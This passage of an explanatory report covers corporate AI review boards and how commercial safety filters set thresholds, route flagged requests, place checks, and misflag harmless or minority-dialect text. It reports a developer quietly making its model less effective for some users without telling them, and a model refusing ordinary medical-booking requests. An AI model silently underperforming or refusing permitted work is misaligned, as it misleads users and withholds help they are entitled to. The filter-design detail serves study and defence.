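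These accounts may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, though those with the worst experiences may have been the least free to do so.

The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues covers many more workplaces. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for others, and followed citations until they found nothing new. All the papers were peer reviewed and dated from August 2025 or earlier. The nine researchers work at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Los Angeles. All of them had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they were partly summarising their own work.

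In studies from before 2022, many practitioners did no fairness testing, or did it on their own initiative after a public scandal. Studies published since 2023 more often describe regular procedures, specialist jobs and oversight committees. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams are understaffed and have to fit their tests into product teams' schedules, and start-ups find it even harder to spare the time. These findings are critical enough that the review is hard to dismiss as publicity for Microsoft.

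There is less evidence on formal boards. Deng and colleagues conclude, citing only two studies, that algorithm review boards modelled on research ethics committees are still rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Most of the 161 studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, so they may not describe the companies now building the most capable models.

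A board's power also depends on the quality of the forms it receives, such as the impact assessments that developers write at Microsoft. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings at one technology organisation that had put considerable effort into templates, workflows and training. In the project meetings they attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A data scientist filling in a template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, and only to show clients that it had complied.

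The study covered one organisation in 2023, and the researchers were not allowed to record the meetings. But it is valuable because they watched people work, whereas most evidence in this field comes from interviews. They also tested a remedy, using a language model to write short, surprising stories about how a practitioner's own product might cause serious harm. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read more ordinary ones. A review board might get better impact assessments by changing what developers read before they fill in the form.

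### A review that holds back the money

Stanford University found a way to make researchers take a review seriously without giving the reviewers a veto. Universities have committees that protect participants in experiments, but under US rules these committees should not consider the long-term effects of applying the research. A project that trains a model on existing data may therefore need no ethical review, even if the model could later harm thousands of people.

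Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they set up to fill this gap. It works with a Stanford institute that funds AI research, and the institute does not release a grant until the review is complete. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers attach a short statement to their grant application. It describes the main risks to society, the principles they will use to reduce them, and how the design of the project applies those principles.
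2. The institute judges the applications on their merits and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology reads the statements. They may accept a statement, raise new risks or suggest a collaborator, and the exchange can go through several rounds.
4. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision.

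Suppose researchers want to build an AI that helps students stay in education. It might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers could respond by working with an expert on inclusive education and testing whether the system helps different groups equally well.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 35 of them for small seed grants. All the large proposals and about ten of the small ones (29%) went through at least one further round with the panel. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that didn't include the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

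These results are encouraging but limited. The people who designed and ran the review also reported the results, although they brought in other researchers for the interviews. Applicants may have been polite about a process that controlled their funding. The survey also can't show whether the finished projects did less harm. Still, Stanford published how many proposals its panel sent back, which Microsoft does not do for its Sensitive Uses programme.

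Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff. A company could also withhold computing time. Either would bring teams to the reviewers early and give them a reason to answer questions properly. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had to rely on charm to get that cooperation. Such a requirement would be harder to maintain in a company than in a university, because delaying a product can let a competitor launch first, which is rarely a risk when a research grant is delayed.

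### Should the reviewers be insiders?

Companies have three good arguments for reviewing their own products. Employees can see a project months before the public does, when it is still easy to change. They know the product and how their colleagues build it. They can also discuss a customer's unannounced plans, which the customer might not want to share with outsiders.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) provides some support for the second argument. Jarvers was the AI governance officer at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, and ran a workshop in which they worked out how to meet 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. The developers knew details of their daily work that a governance officer might not, and found that some requirements matched improvements they already wanted to make. They saw others as box-ticking, especially those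 meant to help someone verify their work. This suggests a risk for internal review too, because developers may be least interested in the records that an outsider would need to check their work.

The two researchers don't think insiders are enough. People outside the company may notice harms that its developers can't see, and the people a product affects have a claim to be heard. Outsiders also don't depend on the company for promotion. The Unit 8200 case strongly supports the critics, since it took journalists and their sources to uncover a use that the company's first review had missed.

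But outsiders hired by a company are not fully independent. Deng and colleagues point out that when a company commissions an evaluation, it chooses what the evaluators assess and on what terms. Covington's lawyers worked for Microsoft and had to follow its rule against opening customers' files, and Microsoft wrote the public summary of their findings. Axon's advisers were free to criticise the company but could not make it consult them.

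A sensible compromise would leave the detailed work to employees and give outsiders enough information to judge it. Confidentiality justifies keeping a customer's plans private, but not withholding the overall results. Microsoft, Google and IBM could publish how many proposals their reviewers refused or changed without naming any customers.

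## How does a safety filter decide what to block, and what can a customer change?

A safety filter checks each message in a second or two, without human discussion, whereas Microsoft's reviewers debated one synthetic voice for more than two years. People make the important decisions in advance, when they choose which harms the filter should detect, which examples to train it on and where to set the threshold. The developer makes most of these choices and leaves some to the customer.

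### One question, from pupil to answer

Suppose a publisher builds a history app on Gemini, and a pupil asks it what shrapnel did to soldiers at the Somme. If the publisher has turned the filters on, the request goes through four steps:

1. A filter on Google's servers rates the question for each category of harm. If a rating reaches the publisher's threshold, the request stops there and the model never receives it.
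2. Otherwise, the model writes an answer.
3. The filter rates the answer in the same way.
4. If the answer passes, the pupil sees it. If it fails, Google withholds the text and tells the app why.

The app then has to tell the pupil something. Google advises developers to show a friendly message instead of a blank screen.

Blocking is only one way to deal with a flagged message. The publisher could get Google's ratings without any blocking, then use its own software to put a warning above the answer or send the answer to a teacher. A system can also use a model to rewrite the answer, then check the new version, or it can pass the question to a different model.

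### Sending a request to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. It added them because the model is very good at cybersecurity and biology, where the same question can come from a defender or an attacker. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

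This makes a false positive less harmful, because a student with an innocent chemistry question still gets a decent answer. It also lets the developer set a lower threshold than users would tolerate if every flagged request were refused. Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold, and at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. It reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biologist would trigger them far more often than a novelist.

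Anthropic initially treated requests for help with developing advanced AI models differently from other categories, and could make Fable less effective without telling the user. Willison, a software developer and blogger, relayed a report in Wired that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and would make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. This was an improvement, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor has no reason to look for a better one.

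Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August 2026. The company now describes the category as covering a large fraction of the questions in fields such as virology and drug design that could be used for good or harm. It still does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research.

### Teaching a filter by example

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers traditionally build a filter by writing a policy that defines the harm, collecting thousands of examples, labelling each one safe or unsafe under the policy, and training a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier learns the rules only from the labelled examples, so if the people labelling them treat "I'll kill you" as a threat even when it's a joke, the filter will probably do the same. To change a rule, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

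*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the South Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, describes this process in detail for a filter specializing in finance, medicine and law. General filters can miss harmful requests in technical language. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so answering the request could help someone mislead investors.

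The team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and used a language model to write harmful prompts about them. They also produced harmless prompts on the same sensitive subjects, so the filter would not learn to treat the subject itself as dangerous. They added real conversations with chatbots and prompts written by people. They took harmful answers from an older model that complied with bad requests more readily than current models do.

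Three language models from different companies then sorted the items into 13 categories of harm, such as fraud or violence, or marked them harmless. The team kept an item only if at least two of the three chose the same category. They ended up with 58,928 items and set aside 2,275 expert-checked ones for testing. On this test, the finished filter beat WildGuard, a leading general filter, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

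The agreement rule removed 4.8% of the specialist items, including any that all three models labelled harmful but for different reasons. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the kind of difficult case a filter will have to handle in use. The labels also contain value judgements, which customers get with the finished filter. For example, a question about making a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds, is labelled harmful even though, according to the accompanying explanation, the practice isn't always illegal.

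### Filters that read the policy

A newer kind of filter does read the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a language model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and gives a verdict. The customer writes the policy, so a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use it to look for fake reviews. The history publisher could allow graphic descriptions of old battles but forbid instructions for making a bomb. If a rule worked badly, the publisher could change it by editing the policy's text.

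Customers can build on existing rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar filter that comes with more than 80 specific types of risk. When the filter runs, a customer can apply all of them, select a few, make them broader or narrower, or add rules for its own field.

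OpenAI found two drawbacks to this flexibility. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out relevant messages and sends only those to an internal reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some OpenAI launches.

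OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy on a test that presented several policies at once and gave credit only if the model applied every one correctly. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score 47%.

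The model also writes out its reasoning, which can help a customer see why it flagged a message and revise the policy. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented material, even rules that differ from the policy the customer supplied, so a company shouldn't give it to a user as the definitive reason for a block.

### What a Google customer can set

Google's own filters give customers less freedom, because Google defines the categories. Customers can adjust four main categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. *Safety settings*, Google's current guide for developers who use the Gemini API, adds a fifth for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round the safeguards. Some models also have a category for content that could mislead voters.

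Each category has its own threshold. The writer of a violent video game, for example, could allow more dangerous content and still block hate speech. The filter rates content as negligible, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses from these settings:

| Setting | Ratings that the filter blocks | Does the customer receive the ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Block most | Low, medium and high | Yes |
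| Block some | Medium and high | Yes |
| Block few | High | Yes |
| Block none | None | Yes |
| Off | None | No |

"Block none" suits a company that has its own moderation system and wants to feed Google's ratings into it. Google Cloud restricts which customers can use this setting.

Google's fixed blocks cover child sexual abuse material and responses that might reveal sensitive personal data, such as bank account or national identity numbers. Google also describes built-in protections against helping with cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which customers can't switch off either. The publisher can still choose how much gore to allow in its history lessons.

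### Probability or severity

A rating of "high" can refer to probability, which is the filter's estimate of how likely the content is to belong in a harmful category, or to severity, which is how bad the harm would be. Google's guide compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The filter might give the first sentence a higher probability of being unsafe, even though most people would find the second more violent.

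Google Cloud offers two ways to use these ratings. The probability method uses only the probability rating, while the severity method uses both probability and severity and blocks the content if either rating reaches the threshold.

Suppose the model answers the pupil's question about shrapnel, and the filter rates the answer low in probability and high in severity. This rating is plausible, since Google gives historical discussions of violence as an example of that combination. The publisher has chosen "Block some", so the threshold is medium.

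- Under the probability method, the filter compares "low" with "medium". The rating is below the threshold, and the pupil sees the answer.
- Under the severity method, the filter also compares "high" with "medium". The severity rating is above the threshold, so the filter blocks the answer.

The table shows what happens to other combinations at the same threshold.

| Probability | Severity | Probability method | Severity method |
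|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Allow | Allow |
| Low | High | Allow | Block |
| High | Low | Block | Block |
| High | High | Block | Block |

On this description, the severity method blocks everything that the probability method blocks, and sometimes more. It still blocks insults traded between friends, because both methods block messages with a high probability rating and a low severity rating. Its advantage is that it also blocks content that is unlikely to be harmful but would be very harmful if it were. This is a reasonable precaution in an app for vulnerable patients, but less so in one that teaches the history of war.

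A customer may not realise which method is running. The Gemini API uses only probability. Google Cloud's API uses the severity method by default, but the web console where customers try out prompts uses only probability. The publisher could therefore see the shrapnel answer pass in the console, then find that the finished app blocks it at the same threshold.

A prompt in Google Cloud's sample code tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. At the strictest setting, the filter blocks the answer as harassment, even though the insults aren't aimed at a person. It rates both the probability and severity of harassment as medium, so the less strict "Block some" setting would block the answer too.

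### Microsoft's "medium" and Google's "medium"

Microsoft's filter for AI models on its Azure cloud covers four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. For self-harm, Microsoft rates first-aid tips as safe. A message in which a grieving person describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is low, one urging someone to kill themselves is medium, and instructions for suicide are high.

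By default, Microsoft blocks content rated medium or high in both prompts and responses, so the grieving person would get an answer. If a cautious customer lowered the threshold to low, the filter would block the request for help, which is probably the opposite of what the customer wanted.

According to Microsoft's guide, a low threshold flags everything from mild to severe content, while a high threshold flags only the most severe. Yet the guide calls the low threshold the "least restrictive setting" and the high one the "most restrictive", which is backwards. A school that chose "High" for maximum protection would get the loosest setting that still filters anything.

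OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that other companies can use in their own products, takes a third approach and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, as Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* explains. The score expresses the classifier's confidence that a message breaks OpenAI's policy. It isn't a probability, so if 100 messages score 0.9, a customer can't assume that 90 of them break the policy.

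| | Microsoft Azure | Google Gemini API | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Safe, low, medium, high | Negligible, low, medium, high | 0 to 1 |
| Meaning | How severe the content is | How likely it is to be unsafe | How confident the classifier is |
| Default | Blocks medium and high | Off | Returns scores for the customer to use |

A company that moves from Microsoft to Google therefore can't copy its settings across. Both offer a "medium" setting, but Azure's would allow a mild insult even if it was classified with complete confidence, while the Gemini API's could block the same insult because of that high confidence.

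Microsoft lets customers change its filter's defaults, and *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists tools for creating their own categories. But adjusting the filter doesn't prevent every refusal. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that he still received refusals when people tried to book medical appointments, even though he had set the violence and self-harm filters to their loosest level. Microsoft's filter returns an error or a special code, so the polite wording suggests that the refusals came from the model itself, which no filter setting would fix.

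### How Google's filters came to be off

Google once blocked medium-probability harm by default. It now leaves the adjustable filters off unless a customer turns them on.

| Models | Default |
|---|---|
| PaLM, the predecessor of Gemini | Block medium and high; block low too for derogatory and toxic content |
| First Gemini models, from December 2023 | Block medium and high |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Flash-002, 24 September 2024 | No adjustable filters |
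| Newer stable models after that | Block none |
| Gemini 2.5 and later | Off |

Google's *Safety settings* for PaLM described blocking at medium as a baseline suitable for most uses, and Google repeated this in an earlier guide to Gemini. When Google released two updated models in September 2024, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) wrote in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that it would no longer apply the filters to them by default, so that developers could choose the settings that best suited them.

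In its current guide, Google now attributes the default to "the model's inherent safety" instead, and advises customers to change it only if their application consistently needs it. Better training may well have made the filters less necessary, and a filter that rarely catches anything harmful still blocks some innocent messages. But Google also warns that Gemini can still produce harmful responses. This is compatible with its reason only if such responses are rare, and Google doesn't say how often they occur when it explains the default.

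The change from "Block none" to "Off" also matters. Neither setting blocks anything, but with "Block none" the publisher would still receive ratings and could notice that 50 pupils a day were getting alarming answers. A publisher that accepts the default, "Off", receives no ratings, so it has no record of what the filter would have caught and little basis for deciding whether it needs one.

One of Google Cloud's code samples still labels "block medium and above" as the default, but the explanation on the same page lists the default for current models as "Off". A developer who copied the sample without reading the explanation might think a filter was running when it wasn't.

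Updating a model can change the filter too. Google Cloud keeps the filter fixed for each released version of a model but may alter it in the next. A customer posting on Google's forum as ChrisMICDUP reported that the filter rated an abusive message containing a death threat high for harassment under one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and low under the next, with the same code. This is only one user's report, but it fits Google's description of how the filters work.

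Customers do not always choose when to upgrade. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. If the filter changed along with the model, a threshold the publisher had tested could let through different messages than it did in testing.

### Where to put the filter

After setting the thresholds, a customer still has to decide whether to check the question, the answer or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), published in July by researchers at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared these options. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one, and Microsoft's filter checked the text at its medium threshold.

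People then judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was relevant. The researchers counted a response as useful if the user saw it and it was both harmless and relevant. A refusal could count as useful if it addressed what the user had asked. The table converts the researchers' percentages into numbers of conversations.

| Arrangement | Useful responses | Harmful responses shown | Conversations blocked |
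|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,175 | 46 | 0 |
| Check the prompt | 598 | 16 | 622 |
| Check the response | 1,071 | 30 | 120 |
| Check both | 573 | 12 | 651 |
| Check the response and rewrite it if flagged | 1,188 | 30 | 3 |

Checking only the response preserved far more useful answers than checking the prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because modern models already decline or safely handle most harmful requests, so a response filter only has to catch their failures. A prompt filter blocks the conversation before the model has a chance to respond well.

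By default, Microsoft checks both the prompt and the response. In this test, that setting let through the least harm but also produced the fewest useful answers. Compared with checking only the response, it blocked 18 more harmful answers and 498 more useful ones.

Checking both the prompt and the response blocked 65 harmless prompts, compared with 26 when the filter checked only the response, so at most 39 of the 498 lost answers can have been replies to harmless prompts. The other 459 or more were harmless replies to harmful prompts, probably including many polite refusals. Replacing a refusal with an error message does little harm if the user wanted a racist joke, but much more if the user was thinking about suicide and the model had suggested where to get help.

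The best arrangement depends on how many harmful answers a company will accept. A company that could tolerate them in 2.4% of these conversations would check only the response. With a limit of 2%, it would have to check the prompt instead, and with a limit of 1%, it would have to check both. No arrangement got the rate below 0.96%.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, using GPT-5 and a different filter. As before, checking only the response gave the highest share of useful answers (93%, against 84% for checking only the prompt and 83% for checking both), and checking both let through the least harm. Language models did the grading this time, so the order of the three arrangements is more reliable than the exact figures.

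The differences were much smaller when the researchers replayed two days of real traffic, 150,454 messages in all. By their percentages, checking only the response instead of both the prompt and the response would have prevented about 52 blocks and let through about two more harmful responses. An automatic grader labeled the messages because privacy rules prevented people from reading them.

Rewriting flagged responses produced the most promising result. The system first classified the user's intent and the subject of the request. A small language model then wrote either a safer answer or a refusal tailored to the question, and the filter checked the new text once. If the filter flagged it again, the system blocked it. With this method, 117 of the 120 blocked conversations received a response that passed the filter, and human reviewers judged all 117 new responses safe and relevant.

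The number of harmful responses stayed at 30 after rewriting because the system rewrites only flagged responses, and the filter had not flagged these. Reducing that number requires a better filter or a lower threshold.

The fastest version also added little delay, taking just under half a second on average to classify and rewrite a flagged response. A version that used a large language model for the classification took almost 14 seconds. Users would wait longer, because neither figure includes the time taken to generate the original answer or run the filter's own checks.

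In a closer reading of 109 examples, reviewers found that some rewritten responses on subjects close to self-harm had dropped the crisis helplines given in the original. The main results still counted these rewrites as successes because they were harmless and relevant. A company that used rewriting for such conversations would need a separate rule to keep the helplines in.

The study covers single questions in English, so its findings may not apply to long conversations or other languages. They are a particularly poor guide for agents. A filter that checks only the final response can stop a chatbot from showing a cruel message, but it runs too late if an agent has already emailed that message to someone. The system has to check the request or each action before the agent carries it out.

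## What do safety filters get wrong, and for whom?

Because harmful messages are rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose people send a million messages through a service, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
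|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or under 9%, are correct. The filter wrongly flags just one harmless message in a hundred, but there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one.

A moderator who checks these flags will read more than ten harmless messages for each harmful one. At a minute each, the queue takes 182 hours, with more than 166 of them spent on harmless messages. Someone who has just cleared ten jokes may well clear the threat that follows. If the filter blocks messages without a moderator, more than nine in ten of the blocked messages are harmless. A single block is therefore poor evidence against a user, and a company that suspended accounts over one block would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

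Catching more harmful messages would barely improve these odds. Even if a filter caught all 1,000, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the original filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless messages.

The 1% is also an average, and some people's messages are much more likely than others' to be among the mistakes.

### Why a harmless sentence looked toxic

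A classifier built at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity scorer described earlier, once gave the statement "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the mistake to their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments, often in insults, but in only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

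The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the uses of such words. The retrained classifier did better on test sentences about different groups, and almost as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not just their number.

Dixon and colleagues also pointed out that the harm depends on how a website uses the score. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, people will struggle to discuss gay rights. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and then publish the acceptable ones, comments containing the word "gay" will appear sooner than others. If the site publishes all approved comments together, the bias may not affect people whose comments contain the word.

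### A dialect mistaken for abuse

Filters can also penalise people for the way they write. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use, though not always. A classifier they trained on a widely used set of labelled tweets marked 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a bias in the same direction with all five Twitter datasets they tried.

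The people who labelled the tweets were part of the cause. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers, three quarters of them white, whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. When the workers had no further information, 42.5% of their answers were "yes". That share fell to 33.1% when they were told which dialect the tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when they were encouraged to think about the author's likely race. A classifier trained on the first set of answers would learn the workers' unfamiliarity with the dialect along with their views on abuse.

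An average false positive rate can hide a gap like this. Suppose speakers of a dialect write a tenth of the harmless messages in the opening example, and the filter is five times as likely to flag their messages wrongly, roughly the ratio Sap and colleagues found. The average can still be 1%, but these speakers would get more than a third of the wrongful flags.

### Five commercial services

These early classifiers were mostly research models, and companies have had years to correct the problems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether the companies had done so. In 2024 the researchers sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, Perspective API. These services are separate from the Gemini and Azure filters described above.

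The table shows the results for two of their four collections of English text, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The hateful items in one are mostly open abuse, while the other collection concentrates on veiled hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Open abuse: harmless items flagged | Open abuse: hateful items missed | Veiled hate: harmless items flagged | Veiled hate: hateful items missed |
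|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the veiled hate than of the open abuse. Google's service caught nearly all the open abuse, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Perspective's good results on open abuse may overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published that collection.

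The differences between groups were sometimes extreme. In a third collection, partly written by a language model, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 items about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Most of the services tended to miss hate aimed at disabled people, and Microsoft's was especially likely to miss hate aimed at Asian and Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of abuse against these groups. That would be the opposite of the problem with the word "gay", which appeared in too many abusive examples.

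To check that the words themselves caused the errors, the researchers took neutral sentences and swapped a term for a minority with one for the corresponding majority. The minority term usually raised the score, though terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly. The increase was largest for terms for LGBT people, and the word "gay" alone added an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service showed the least bias on this test.

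The services also flagged people who were responding to abuse or using a slur that their own group has reclaimed. Someone who quotes a racist remark to condemn it uses many of the same words as the racist. A filter that relies on those words can therefore block the reply to an insult and let through a politely worded version of the insult.

Some of the errors may have come from the thresholds rather than the classifiers. Several services separated hateful from harmless text better than their yes-or-no decisions suggested, so customers could have improved the results by choosing a different threshold. But only Perspective gave them much guidance on choosing one.

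These results apply to the versions tested, and OpenAI has since released a newer moderation model. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers customers no direct help in moving to another service.

### Filters that clean training data

Developers also use data filters, which remove unwanted text from web pages before a model is trained on them. Unlike the safety filters discussed so far, these don't process users' messages. Users can rephrase a blocked question or complain, but they can't tell which pages a data filter removed.

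In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four data filters, two of which were simple word lists, with three product filters on more than 300,000 sentences from the web. The product filters were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which academic researchers developed.

Kappa measures agreement between two filters. It is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The comparison also included a list of sexual words, which flags any sentence that contains one of them, whatever the sentence means. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more closely with this list (about 0.50) than with Llama Guard.

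Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Among the sentences that no data filter had flagged, over two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which the data filters were not built to detect. A company that replaces one product filter with another may therefore change which kinds of content it blocks, as well as how accurately it blocks them.

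The next table shows how often four of the systems flagged sentences that mentioned particular groups.

| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list (data filter) | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
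| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The rates are so high because the table covers only sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged, so they don't apply to ordinary text.

The gaps are also weaker evidence of bias than the swapped sentences in the study by Hartmann and colleagues, because the sentences about each group differ in other ways. Nearly all the sentences about Central Americans contained a word from the sexual list, so many may have come from pornographic sites or advertisements for sex, and the filters could have removed them for their sexual content rather than the nationality. Whatever the reason, a model trained on the remaining text would have fewer sentences about Central Americans to learn from.

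Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each from a training set. They would have kept 88.5% of those the data filters flagged and 91.3% of those the product filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a drag queen character as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

These percentages are not false positive rates for a product. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were judging training data, where there is more reason to keep unpleasant material than in a chatbot's answers. The two students also disagreed with each other about 15% of the time. The result still suggests that developers should check what a product filter removes before using it to clean training data.

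### A child-safety filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

Most of these tests used only English. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial filter for platforms with young users, in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The 2,332 test cases covered bullying, gambling and four kinds of fraud or manipulation. Many of the harmless cases, such as a bank's real warning about a scam, closely resembled harmful ones.

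| Language | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Surzhyk | 97.9% | 0.0% |

The filter caught at least as much harm in Ukrainian and Surzhyk as in English, though there were only 95 cases in Surzhyk. The higher rate of false alarms in original Ukrainian came from seven harmful messages that had been rewritten to make them harmless, so it may be due more to the rewriting than to the language.

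How often the filter caught a message depended more on the speaker's role than on the language. It caught 95.1% of messages from people doing harm and 89.9% of those from victims describing ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of reports from third parties, such as a pupil who writes that classmates are threatening a friend. A school that relied on the filter to flag such reports could miss more than a third of them.

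The service lets customers declare what kind of conversation it is checking, but Tuzhykov did not use this option in the main test. In a later run with the option on, the filter caught 87.6% of harmful messages in conversations labelled as helpline chats, down from 92.9%. The lower rate could suit a helpline where a counsellor is already in the conversation, but not a platform that needs the filter to alert a counsellor.

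Here too, most flags can be wrong when harm is rare. If 1% of messages were harmful, between 18% and 36% of the flags for bullying, recruiting people to move stolen money, and tricking people into giving up information would be right. The filter flagged no harmless English messages in the other three categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless cases. The true false positive rate could therefore be as high as 3.2%, in which case only about one flag in five would be right.

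The filter may do worse on real messages, because language models wrote all the test cases. It caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude but only 19 of the 28 (68%) written by Qwen, a model Tuzhykov reserved for a small separate check. The company that paid for the study was working for the filter's maker, although the maker could correct only factual errors in the paper. Given that connection, the finding about third-party reports is more persuasive than the good overall scores.

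### When the answer changes

Tuzhykov ran the whole test three times on the same version of the filter, and 3.2% of the cases got a different decision in at least one run. A user could therefore send a borderline message twice and have it blocked only once.

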